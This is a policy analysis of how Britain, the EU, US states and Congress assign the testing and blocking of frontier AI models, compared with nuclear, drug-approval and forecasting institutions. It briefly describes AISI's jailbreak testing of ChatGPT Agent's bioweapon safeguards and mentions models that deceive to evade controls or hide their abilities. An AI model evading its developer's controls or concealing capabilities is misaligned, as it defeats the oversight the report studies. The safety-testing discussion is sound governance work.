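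AISI's findings reach the science minister through the ministry's officials. They can also reach the prime minister more directly through Jade Leung, who is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, as Transformer first reported. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. If AISI finds that a model can break into a common type of server, the centre can warn the people who run those servers.

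Because Leung holds both jobs, the testers have access to a national leader, which CAISI lacked during the dispute over Anthropic's models. But that access depends on one person, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser. Other departments also have no text to dispute when advice is given in conversation.

AISI reports its findings directly to developers. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI described how AISI had tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers versions of the model that didn't refuse requests, and let them read the reasoning of the software that monitored conversations. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that work on almost any forbidden question. When they found a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguard and the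 testers attacked it again. They sent more than a dozen reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI's changes included fixing the product's settings and retraining the filters.

This is good evidence that outside testers find faults a developer has missed, but weak evidence about how a developer would respond to unwelcome advice, since OpenAI wanted those faults fixed and could fix them quickly. If AISI told Tarn to hold Tarn 5 back for six months, the company could launch it anyway.

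AISI drafts its own findings, and the developer can comment on them for a period the two sides agree on. Only the developer can stop the release, which otherwise goes ahead. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but in mid-2026 AISI still had no regulatory powers.

Having no power helps AISI in one respect, because a company has less reason to hide a weak safeguard from testers who can't fine it. Similarly, the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model reveals more when the decider's goals are close to the expert's own. The drawback is that a company can also withdraw its cooperation. In early 2024, some developers still hadn't provided the early access they had promised at a summit the previous November.

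### The European Commission can recall a model

The EU's AI Office sits inside the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice tests its own model, usually with some help from outside evaluators, and writes a report. It normally sends the report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model in Europe. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so the model again launches by default.

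If the office has doubts, it can demand documents. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. The Commission may then tell the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

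The AI Office's staff investigate and prepare the case, but the Commission decides, meaning the 27 commissioners or someone they have delegated the decision to. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts against it. The company can also challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic got no chance to respond before the American order of June 2026.

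A *scientific panel* of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. They must be independent of AI developers. They can send the office a formal warning, called a *qualified alert*, if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if they think a model belongs in the AI Act's strictest category and its developer has not treated it that way. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to.

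The panel therefore has some control over what the office considers, but none over what it decides. This is still useful because the panel can make sure that the office has a written warning on file before a disaster, and officials who ignored it would have to explain themselves afterwards. *Challenger*'s engineers had no formal way to put their objection in front of NASA's senior officials. But the panel's experts have other jobs and no right to test a model on their own. They also have to ask the Commission to request a company's documents, so they may not learn enough to justify an alert.

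The Commission also has interests that could make it slow to act. Its AI Office promotes AI research and innovation as well as enforcing the law. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and most of the models it might recall are American. Commissioners don't take instructions from national governments, so they are better protected from a single president or prime minister than any American official is, but they still have these competing aims.

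### Who must be responsible inside the company

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice also requires AI companies that sign it to assign four internal responsibilities for *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

A board committee or another independent body normally oversees how the company handles the risk. Executives who run activities such as research and product development have to manage the risk their work creates, and at least one other executive supports and monitors them. Somebody such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the whole process works.

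The third job matters most for the dispute about where safety staff should sit. Under the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI has signed the code, but its safety teams now report to its chief research officer. This would not fit the arrangement unless an executive outside research does the monitoring. The code allows alternatives, so OpenAI could also argue that it meets the code's aim in another way.

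The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a requirement would have helped OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Meta refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still applies to it, so it must show by other means that it manages the risks.

California and New York have taken a lighter approach. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, including a description of their internal governance practices. Neither law specifies what those practices should be, so a company could comply by stating that its chief executive makes every decision alone.

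| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Assign four separate responsibilities and provide resources | Publish the company's governance practices | Publish the company's governance practices, and tell the state who owns the company |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent public threat | 72 hours |
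| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A disclosure rule still has some force. Once a company has published its process, investors, reporters and its own staff can notice when it does something else, and California can fine it for failing to follow its framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, companies must also create confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns, and the law protects those employees from retaliation. Directors must receive regular summaries of these reports, so a warning can reach the board even if the head of research doesn't want it to. New York did not copy this part of the law.

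The fines are small for companies this size. If delaying a flagship model by one day costs a developer $10 million in sales, that is more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. The incident rules may have more effect, because they cover events that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls, a case that an early federal draft left out.

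Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*. At the federal level, the Trump administration has an accord with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The committee resembles the oversight set out in the EU's code, but the accord is voluntary.

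### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three American bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would examine the models and what would happen while the government decided.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill relies on private, government-licensed *independent verification organisations*. In the July version, they would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate, and an auditor would certify that each large developer followed its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation praised this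 design for using the industry's specialists and letting standards change with the technology. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even if its developer was using it only internally.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on private verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would in effect write into law the unofficial clearance that OpenAI waited for in the summer.

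The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It could also require humans to keep a meaningful role in AI research, which would allow it to ban fully automated research.

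| Design | Who tests or checks? | Who could block a model? | What is the default? | Who can dismiss the decider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, if the developer agrees | Only the developer | Launch | Not applicable |
| EU | The developer and outside evaluators, then the AI Office if it has doubts | The Commission | Launch | The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Launch | The president |
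| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The new regulator in Commerce | Wait for approval | The president, directly or through the commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Launch if the model meets the standards and the secretary doesn't object | The president |

Private verifiers could grow faster than a government office because they can pay specialists market salaries. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient ones will attract more customers. Boeing had a similar conflict of interest, since its managers had power over the employees who approved its aircraft. Commerce's power to withdraw a verifier's licence reduces this problem only if Commerce can tell which verifiers are lenient, and it needs its own testers to do that.

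Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their pay, but they may still grow sympathetic to people they work with every day. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at American power stations to another site after several years.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Unusually, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

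How much this matters depends on how many reviewers there are. Suppose five models arrive on the same day and the agency reviews them one at a time, taking 20 days for each. It finishes three in 60 days, and under Gottheimer's rule the other two are released unreviewed. Under a rule like MONITOR's, the last two wait until days 80 and 100. A small budget makes the first rule less safe and the second slower, so Congress can't sensibly choose a default without also deciding how many reviewers to hire.

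### Little protection from the White House

The White House could influence the decision under all three bills. The president can dismiss a commerce secretary at any time and for any reason, so a secretary who wanted to keep the job would find it hard to block a model the president wanted released, or to allow one the president wanted stopped.

The FRONTIER Act's July version gave most of the routine work to a new under secretary for AI security. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that this officer would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The commerce secretary would appoint the officer, so the Senate could not question the candidate first. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does little to set up the office.

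A law would still improve on the arrangements of 2026. Officials could no longer end the testers' job with a phone call, and a developer could ask a court whether the government had followed the statute. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

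That bill's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary could almost at once issue emergency orders to stop a model, but most other measures, including the testing system meant to inform those orders, would start only after 18 months. OpenAI took less time than that to go from publishing a framework that left the safeguards for a Critical model undecided to releasing such a model.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then must be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House on their own, but they would need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.

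### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to make sure its reactors were safe. The AEC gave its regulators a separate director in 1961. But the same five commissioners supervised both regulation and reactor development, and the development side controlled the money for safety research.

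This caused trouble over emergency cooling, which has to stop a reactor's fuel from melting if a pipe breaks. The regulators wanted more experiments on the reactors that utilities were already building. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, gave priority to a new type called the breeder. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling rules. In 1973 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division.

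The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its licensing and safety work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its work on reactor development and weapons went to another agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The NRC had five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party. By law, a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The NRC also got its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the officials promoting nuclear power to fund experiments whose results might be unwelcome.

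The people changed much less. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory side and brought their rules and habits with them, and the first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the NRC regulated. Four years of separation had changed who paid the regulators and who could dismiss their leaders, but had not made the regulators sceptical enough of the industry.

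This evidence is not enough to call the split a failure. The accident happened at one plant, and nobody can say how an undivided AEC would have handled the industry's growth. The NRC also tightened its rules considerably after the accident, which an agency still responsible for promoting reactors might have resisted. The split most clearly helped research, because the old arrangement had visibly stopped regulators from getting evidence there.

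### Does CAISI belong in the Commerce Department?

Some members of Congress see a similar conflict at the Commerce Department, whose mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reported that a House bill would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State.

The comparison with the AEC is only partly convincing, because the pressure at Commerce is real but weaker than it was at the AEC. The AEC designed reactors, paid for their development and had staked its reputation on them, whereas Commerce doesn't build AI models. Commerce also issued the June order against Anthropic, so a department that promotes business can act against one of the country's most valuable companies.

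The proposed alternatives have conflicts of their own. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put compulsory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy has experience with secrets and dangerous materials, but it also inherited the AEC's promotional role and has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The War Department wants to use the most capable models itself. Moving CAISI to either department would replace its current host's interest in sales with an interest in having the technology.

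Moving CAISI out of Commerce also wouldn't have saved Collin Burns's job as its director, because the White House ended his tenure. The 1974 law's fixed terms, limits on dismissal and separate research budget would have helped. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, and CAISI its own funding and a right to publish its findings, while leaving it in Commerce. An independent commission would offer more protection, but it would take longer to create, and its members might be slow to agree in an emergency. After Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Congress kept the five and strengthened the chairman.

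Legal protections for an agency's independence can also weaken. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review, and in June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. An AI commission modelled on the NRC could face similar reviews and dismissals.

Removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry also has a drawback. Critics have long accused the NRC of treating every delay as harmless, because nobody blames it for a reactor that a company never builds. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. If Congress separates AI testing from the promotion of commerce, it could require the new body to publish an estimate of the benefits lost to each delay, next to its estimate of the danger.

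## Measured effects on speed and quality

Legislators choosing who should judge AI models can learn from what happened when other institutions reassigned similar work. Researchers have measured this mainly outside AI, in presidential orders, drug approvals, economic forecasts and the management of US federal programmes. Their studies cover quality more than speed, and few separate the effect of the reassignment from the effects of other changes.

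### Who writes executive orders

An *executive order* is an instruction from the US president to the officials who work for them. In *By Executive Order* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige traced the origins of more than 500 orders and found that most began in departments and agencies rather than with White House staff, even though executive orders look like the clearest case of a leader deciding alone. Selin stresses this finding in *Reconsidering Agencies as Active Participants in Theories of Political Control*.

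Under rules dating from 1962, each draft goes to the president's budget office and then to the attorney general, who checks that it is legal. The budget office usually asks the departments concerned for comments. Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive* describes the result as a negotiation between the president's staff and the departments. Even when a department writes the first draft, only the president can sign the text.

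An order drafted in a department probably takes longer than one drafted in the White House, because the department's own officials have to agree on it before anyone else sees it. White House staff can also shorten or skip the comment round. President Trump signed 26 executive orders on the first day of his second term, but his advisers had prepared many of them before he took office, so the drafting took much longer than a day. Rudalevige (2026) warns in *Swept Away* that counting such directives doesn't measure how much they matter, although he thinks that together they had an important effect.

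Comparing the average number of days each route takes would be misleading. A president facing an emergency will ask the White House staff to write an order that night, while a department is more likely to propose a technical change to a programme it runs. The urgent order would have moved quickly whoever wrote it. The two routes also have no common starting point for counting days, since a department's proposal may begin with a dated letter and the president's order with an unrecorded conversation.

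Orders that departments developed gave the officials carrying them out less discretion, even after allowing for how important the order was and how much authority it delegated. This may be because people who know a programme write more exact instructions for it, or because departments propose narrower changes. Without a measure of how well the orders worked, nobody can say which group drafts better ones.

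### A faster route for drugs

Career scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and their immediate supervisors have nearly always decided whether to approve a new medicine, usually after six to ten months. In June 2025 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a much faster route for selected drugs. A drug could qualify if, for example, it met a large medical need, it cost patients less or its maker moved production to the United States.

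The vouchers came with a new council of senior officials. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that review teams still write their own recommendations, the council discusses them, and the FDA centre responsible for the product then decides as usual. But Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the programme, that the senior officials voted on approvals and the staff reviewers had no vote.

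Both accounts can be partly true, because the centres' leaders sit on the council and might simply follow its vote. According to Public Citizen's *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, the FDA also stated on a February 2026 slide that managers could override the reviewers under existing procedures. The reviewers kept the authority to draft in both accounts, which differ on how much of the authority to decide moved up to their bosses.

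The council had little time to use whatever power it had. Under the agency's staff manual, reviewers must share background material at least three to five days before the council meets, and the council meets one or two weeks before the target date, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme. Three days is enough time for senior officials to read the material and ask good questions, but not to reanalyse a clinical trial.

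### Three clocks

The FDA promised to finish reviews in one to two months, compared with the ten to twelve months it gave as typical. Whether it kept this promise depends on whether the review time is counted from when a company submits its application or from when the FDA formally files it. The FDA normally has up to 60 days after submission to check that the application is complete and file it, and the promised one to two months begin only at filing.

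The table shows three approvals for which all the dates are known. It combines the consumer group's dates for vouchers with times from *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), a fact-check of the health secretary's statements.

| Product | What the FDA had to judge | Days from voucher | Days from submission | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zongertinib | Wider use of an approved lung cancer drug | 112 | 104 | 44 |
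| Tecvayli with Darzalex Faspro | New combination of approved blood cancer drugs | 80 | 90 | 55 |
| Foundayo | New weight-loss pill | 146 | 71 | 50 |

All three met the target by the FDA's clock, averaging 50 days, but they averaged 88 days from submission. The time from voucher to approval is the least useful of the three measures for judging the reviewers, because it includes any time the company spends preparing its application. Eli Lilly, which makes Foundayo, submitted its application about 75 days after it got the voucher.

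The consumer group found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the vouchers. One of them, for the cancer drug Bizengri, came just three days after the announcement. The FDA evidently announced that voucher near the end of its review, so the three-day figure mostly reflects the timing of the announcement. Without Bizengri, the average is 119 days.

Measuring review time from filing also rewards the agency for moving work before filing. At a public hearing in June 2026, an FDA official described a 60-day period before submission, then two or three weeks to submit and check the application, then a review of one or two months, according to Fierce Biotech's *At first public hearing for FDA’s CNPV program, industry support meets*. These stages total 104 to 141 days, which is still much faster than usual but closer to four months than to one.

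### Faster than what?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, compared approvals in about 45 and 55 days with an average of 310 days for new drugs. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, called this "comparing apples and gorillas". The quick approvals were for new uses of cancer drugs that the FDA already knew well. The FDA took 235 days from submission to approve zongertinib's original application and 104 days to approve its wider use, but the second review was much easier. The agency had also approved an HIV drug 42 days after submission in 1996, long before these vouchers existed.

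Foundayo is better evidence that the programme saved time. It was a new molecule, and the FDA approved it 294 days before the deadline that would otherwise have applied. But it belongs to a class of drugs regulators had known for two decades, and the FDA might have finished early without the programme.

The list of approvals also leaves out the drugs that took longer. Of the nine products that received vouchers on 16 October 2025, the FDA had approved two and turned down one by 20 May 2026. The other six still had no approval after seven months, though some of their makers may not have submitted complete applications. By November, the agency had approved 12 of the 22 products with vouchers, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*.

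Reviewers missed some targets because they found problems. In January 2026 Reuters reported that reviewers had delayed a decision on bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the risk of abuse. They delayed a decision on Tzield, a diabetes drug, by more than a month after reports of a death, a seizure and a blood clot. As many as four decisions were late, according to The Pharma Letter's *Reported delays to FDA reviews under new fast-track program* (2026). These delays hurt the programme's record on speed, but they are also evidence that the scientists could still slow a review.

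It's doubtful that the council caused the faster approvals. The programme also gave companies more contact with reviewers, let them submit material early and put their applications ahead of others. The FDA's dermatology division reportedly had to work only on bitopertin for a time. A council meeting adds a step to the review process. BioSpace, citing Reuters, reported that the council had gone dormant by November and had not examined the two most recent approvals. Drugs with vouchers could evidently be approved without it.

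The FDA's drug centre had lost nearly a fifth of its staff, so reviewers who hurried one application probably had less time for others. Nobody has published a full measure of speed, which would include the drugs that waited longer because they had no voucher.

### Did the reviews get worse?

Critics of the programme mostly expected political leaders to push bad drugs past cautious scientists. Some reports fit that expectation. Lilly asked the FDA to check its Foundayo application in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and they settled on two weeks. A person involved told the Associated Press that when reviewers pointed out gaps in the application, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A health department spokesman replied that reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

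In the Tzield case, however, the senior official was more cautious than the staff. FDA staff wanted to approve the drug for people aged eight and older who had recently developed type 1 diabetes. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, thought the risks outweighed the benefits and worried about viral infections and cancer. This account initially came from unnamed sources, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. In June, a memo by Høeg's successor described repeated interventions and the overruling of career staff, according to Public Citizen. The day before the first reports, Makary claimed that every decision during his time in charge followed the review team's recommendation.

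The FDA dismissed Høeg in May and approved Tzield in June for patients aged 8 to 17, about eight months after the drug received its voucher. Sanofi, the manufacturer, still has to confirm the benefit in a trial with results expected in 2028 (BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield after requesting to revoke*). Until then, nobody can say whether Høeg or the staff assessed the drug more accurately. The intervention slowed the review, although the programme was meant to speed reviews up.

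Older research gives some reason to worry about fast reviews. Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) compared drugs that the FDA approved through its existing expedited routes between 1997 and 2014 with drugs it approved through ordinary review. The agency later changed the safety information on the expedited drugs' labels 38 per cent more often, and changed the most serious warnings 48 per cent more often. The programme's critics quote both figures.

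That study doesn't show that speed caused the extra warnings. Expedited drugs tend to treat serious illnesses for which the FDA accepts greater uncertainty, and sicker patients may suffer more side effects from any drug. The reviews in the study also lasted months longer than the new ones. If speed was part of the cause, the voucher drugs could do worse, but 12 approvals over less than a year are too few to tell.

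Drug companies viewed the programme more favourably, as one would expect of its main beneficiaries. At the June hearing, Johnson & Johnson praised its close contact with reviewers, and the maker of Bizengri said that the voucher had cut the review from ten months to six weeks. But a patient with a rare bile duct cancer also gains from getting a drug eight months earlier, and any account of quality should include that gain. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's office for new drugs until 2025, saw merits in the programme but thought its timetable was too short for a thorough evaluation, according to RAPS's *DIA former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

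### Who may sign?

Congress created the FDA's other priority programmes and set rules for who could use them. For the vouchers, the FDA relied on its general authority to carry out the drug laws. That authority may well be enough to let the agency review some applications faster, but it is a weaker basis for choosing drugs by price, since the FDA has said it has no statutory authority over what companies charge. Ten of the 22 products belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

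Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) quotes Harvard researchers who called the voucher programme "ripe for both abuse and legal challenge" because its criteria were broad and opaque. A consumer group could find no public reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers.

Senior officials had doubts too. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the drug centre, declined to sign approvals under the programme. Sara Brenner, the agency's second-ranking official, was to sign them instead but also declined after looking into the legal questions. The job then passed to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer. An official who signs an approval certifies that the drug is safe and effective, and may have to answer for it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Makary had given senior officials more influence over the decision without making clear who was responsible for it.

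By November, Reuters had reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the FDA had shelved the programme and was no longer advancing new voucher requests. The FDA said that work was continuing and that career staff were still reviewing the drugs with vouchers.

### Britain takes the forecast away from the Treasury

Economic forecasts are easier to judge than drug reviews because the actual figures are known within a few years. Until 2010, British chancellors (finance ministers) published forecasts made by their own department, the Treasury. A chancellor who expected strong growth could promise more spending without admitting to more borrowing. In 2010 a new government gave the job of forecasting to an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). This separated forecasting from decisions on taxes and spending, which the chancellor still makes.

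The main evidence on the quality of the OBR's forecasts is a 2023 working paper by the OBR. It found that the OBR's forecasts of economic growth and government borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, and about as accurate as those of outside forecasters, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*. The OBR was assessing its own forecasts, but it publishes them, so anyone can check the calculations. The law also requires it to assess its accuracy at least once a year, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026).

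The reform's results looked much less favourable after two years than after thirteen. Conway's *OBR*, a journalist's post from the 2012–13 financial year, carried a headline saying that the office had so far been less reliable than the Treasury. The economy had grown by only 0.9 per cent over a period for which the OBR had expected far more. Its borrowing forecasts had been close, though, and its own *Forecast evaluation report* from those years called them unusually accurate.

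The two forecasters also worked through different shocks, the financial crisis for the Treasury and the pandemic for the OBR. Suppose a forecaster misses growth by 1 percentage point in an ordinary year and by 10 points in a year with an unforeseeable shock. Its average error is 1 point over ten ordinary years, but 1.9 points if one of those years has a shock, although the forecaster is no less skilled. Comparing each body with outside forecasters over the same years helps with this problem. The OBR did about as well as its competitors on that test.

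Independent forecasters still depend on others for their facts. Before the OBR's forecast of March 2024, the Treasury knew about £10 billion of spending pressures that it had not reported to the office, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*. The deficit for the following financial year came in at £153 billion, well above the forecast. A new government had also raised departments' budgets, partly to cover those pressures. The OBR's error therefore came partly from a later political choice and partly from not having information that it should have had.

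The transfer slows budgets somewhat, because the chancellor normally gives the OBR ten weeks' notice before one. In September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast. The price of government bonds fell sharply, and within weeks he had lost his job and his successor had cancelled most of the cuts. The missing forecast was one reason for the fall, because investors normally used the OBR's forecasts to judge whether the government could afford its plans. The size of the cuts and the weak position of some pension funds also contributed.

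### Optimism in the eurozone

Finance ministries elsewhere face a similar temptation. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). Governments systematically overestimated their budget balances, by an average of 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead.

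In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) looked for a motive for governments' optimism about their budgets. Eurozone countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel and Schreger found that governments already over this limit were especially optimistic and systematically forecast a rapid improvement that did not come. Such a forecast lets a finance minister promise to obey the rule next year without raising taxes or cutting spending now.

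This bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced budget forecasts. In one respect, this is better evidence than the British comparison, because it ties the benefit to the situation in which a government has most reason to deceive itself. If independent forecasters were merely more skilled, they would probably help about equally in all years.

The main weakness is that countries choose whether to have such an institution. A government that cares about honest budgets may create one, but would have made more honest forecasts even without it. The eurozone also has few members, and their economies rise and fall together, so the forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. National balanced-budget rules also reduced the bias, and a country may have adopted them at around the same time as the institution.

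### Political appointees and career managers

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis, compared US federal programmes managed by political appointees with those managed by career civil servants. The title refers to the senator behind the 1883 law that began to replace patronage with a professional civil service.

Lewis compared scores for about 600 federal programmes and found that those run by political appointees scored several points lower than those run by career managers, even after he allowed for differences such as programme size and type. The scores, from 0 to 100, came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's budget office used to assess programmes. The office asked roughly 25 questions about each programme. Results counted for half of the score, purpose and management for 20 per cent each, and planning for 10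 per cent.

Lewis then examined the managers' backgrounds. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, including more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with higher scores. Career managers had worked longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in their jobs, and both were associated with higher scores. Knowing the particular organisation seems to have mattered more than general ability, although Lewis could show only correlations.

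Nick Gallo and Lewis divided the appointees further in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012). Programmes under people who had come from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those under other appointees or career managers. This makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from giving appointees harder programmes, unless presidents gave the hardest ones to campaign and party appointees, which they have little reason to do. But presidents may put these appointees in charge of low-priority programmes, which might have scored badly under anyone.

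The scores are open to doubt. A 5-point difference in the total could come from a 10-point difference on results, which would matter to the public, or a 25-point difference on management, which might mean little more than better paperwork. Civil servants in the budget office did much of the scoring and may have favoured managers who were also civil servants. But they worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, which gave them a reason to score those appointees generously.

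These studies are also only indirectly about drafting, because they compare people who run programmes for years, not people who write an assessment or make one decision. They support the view that a unit suffers when its leaders come from outside and soon leave, but they provide little evidence on whether career staff should make the final decision.

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Leaders usually take work away from a group after it has done badly, which makes almost any change look like an improvement. Suppose a forecaster's error each year is randomly 1, 2 or 3 points, with equal chances. A government replaces the forecaster after two years of 3-point errors. The new forecaster is equally skilled and will average 2-point errors, so the government will think the replacement cut the error by a third. Britain created the OBR just after a financial crisis that the Treasury had failed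 to foresee, so some improvement was likely whoever took over.

Leaders also decide which cases go to which group. The FDA's vouchers went partly to drugs that were easy to review, which made the new route look fast. A president may send an appointee to fix a programme that is already failing, which makes appointees look bad. The bank studies had a similar problem, because careful banks may choose strong risk officers. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a programme's budget, but not for those that only the president's staff knew about.

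Even an exact duration means little without a comparison. OpenAI waited 13 days between the limited and general releases of GPT-5.6, but nobody knows how much of that time it would have spent on its own further checks anyway. Random selection would solve much of this problem. If the FDA had chosen randomly among equally suitable drugs, it could have compared review times and later safety warnings between the drugs it chose and those it didn't. The FAA came close to random assignment when its inspectors and Boeing's staff certified aircraft in alternate weeks.

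Another advantage of forecasts is that they are often wrong in small ways. The OBR publishes dozens of figures twice a year and later learns how far off each one was. A safety team that judges whether a model could cause a disaster may work for a decade without learning whether its judgement was good.

Suppose one way of approving models leads to a disaster in 1 per cent of releases and another in 2 per cent. After 50 releases, the safer method has a 61 per cent chance of having had no disasters, and the riskier one has a 36 per cent chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 2,300 releases under each method. At one release a month, that would take more than 190 years per method.

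Counting smaller failures can partly fill the gap. Regulators count changes to drug labels, and AI companies could count safeguards that outsiders break soon after release, or dangerous abilities that testers missed. These counts help only if small failures have the same causes as large ones. A team could become very good at catching flattery or ordinary hacking tricks and still miss a model that hides what it can do.

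The table gives each study's result. Confidence here means confidence that moving the work caused the effect, except where it says otherwise.

| Evidence | What it compares | Speed | Quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudalevige's executive orders | Departments and White House staff as drafters | Probably slower when departments draft | No direct measure | High that departments draft most orders; low on speed |
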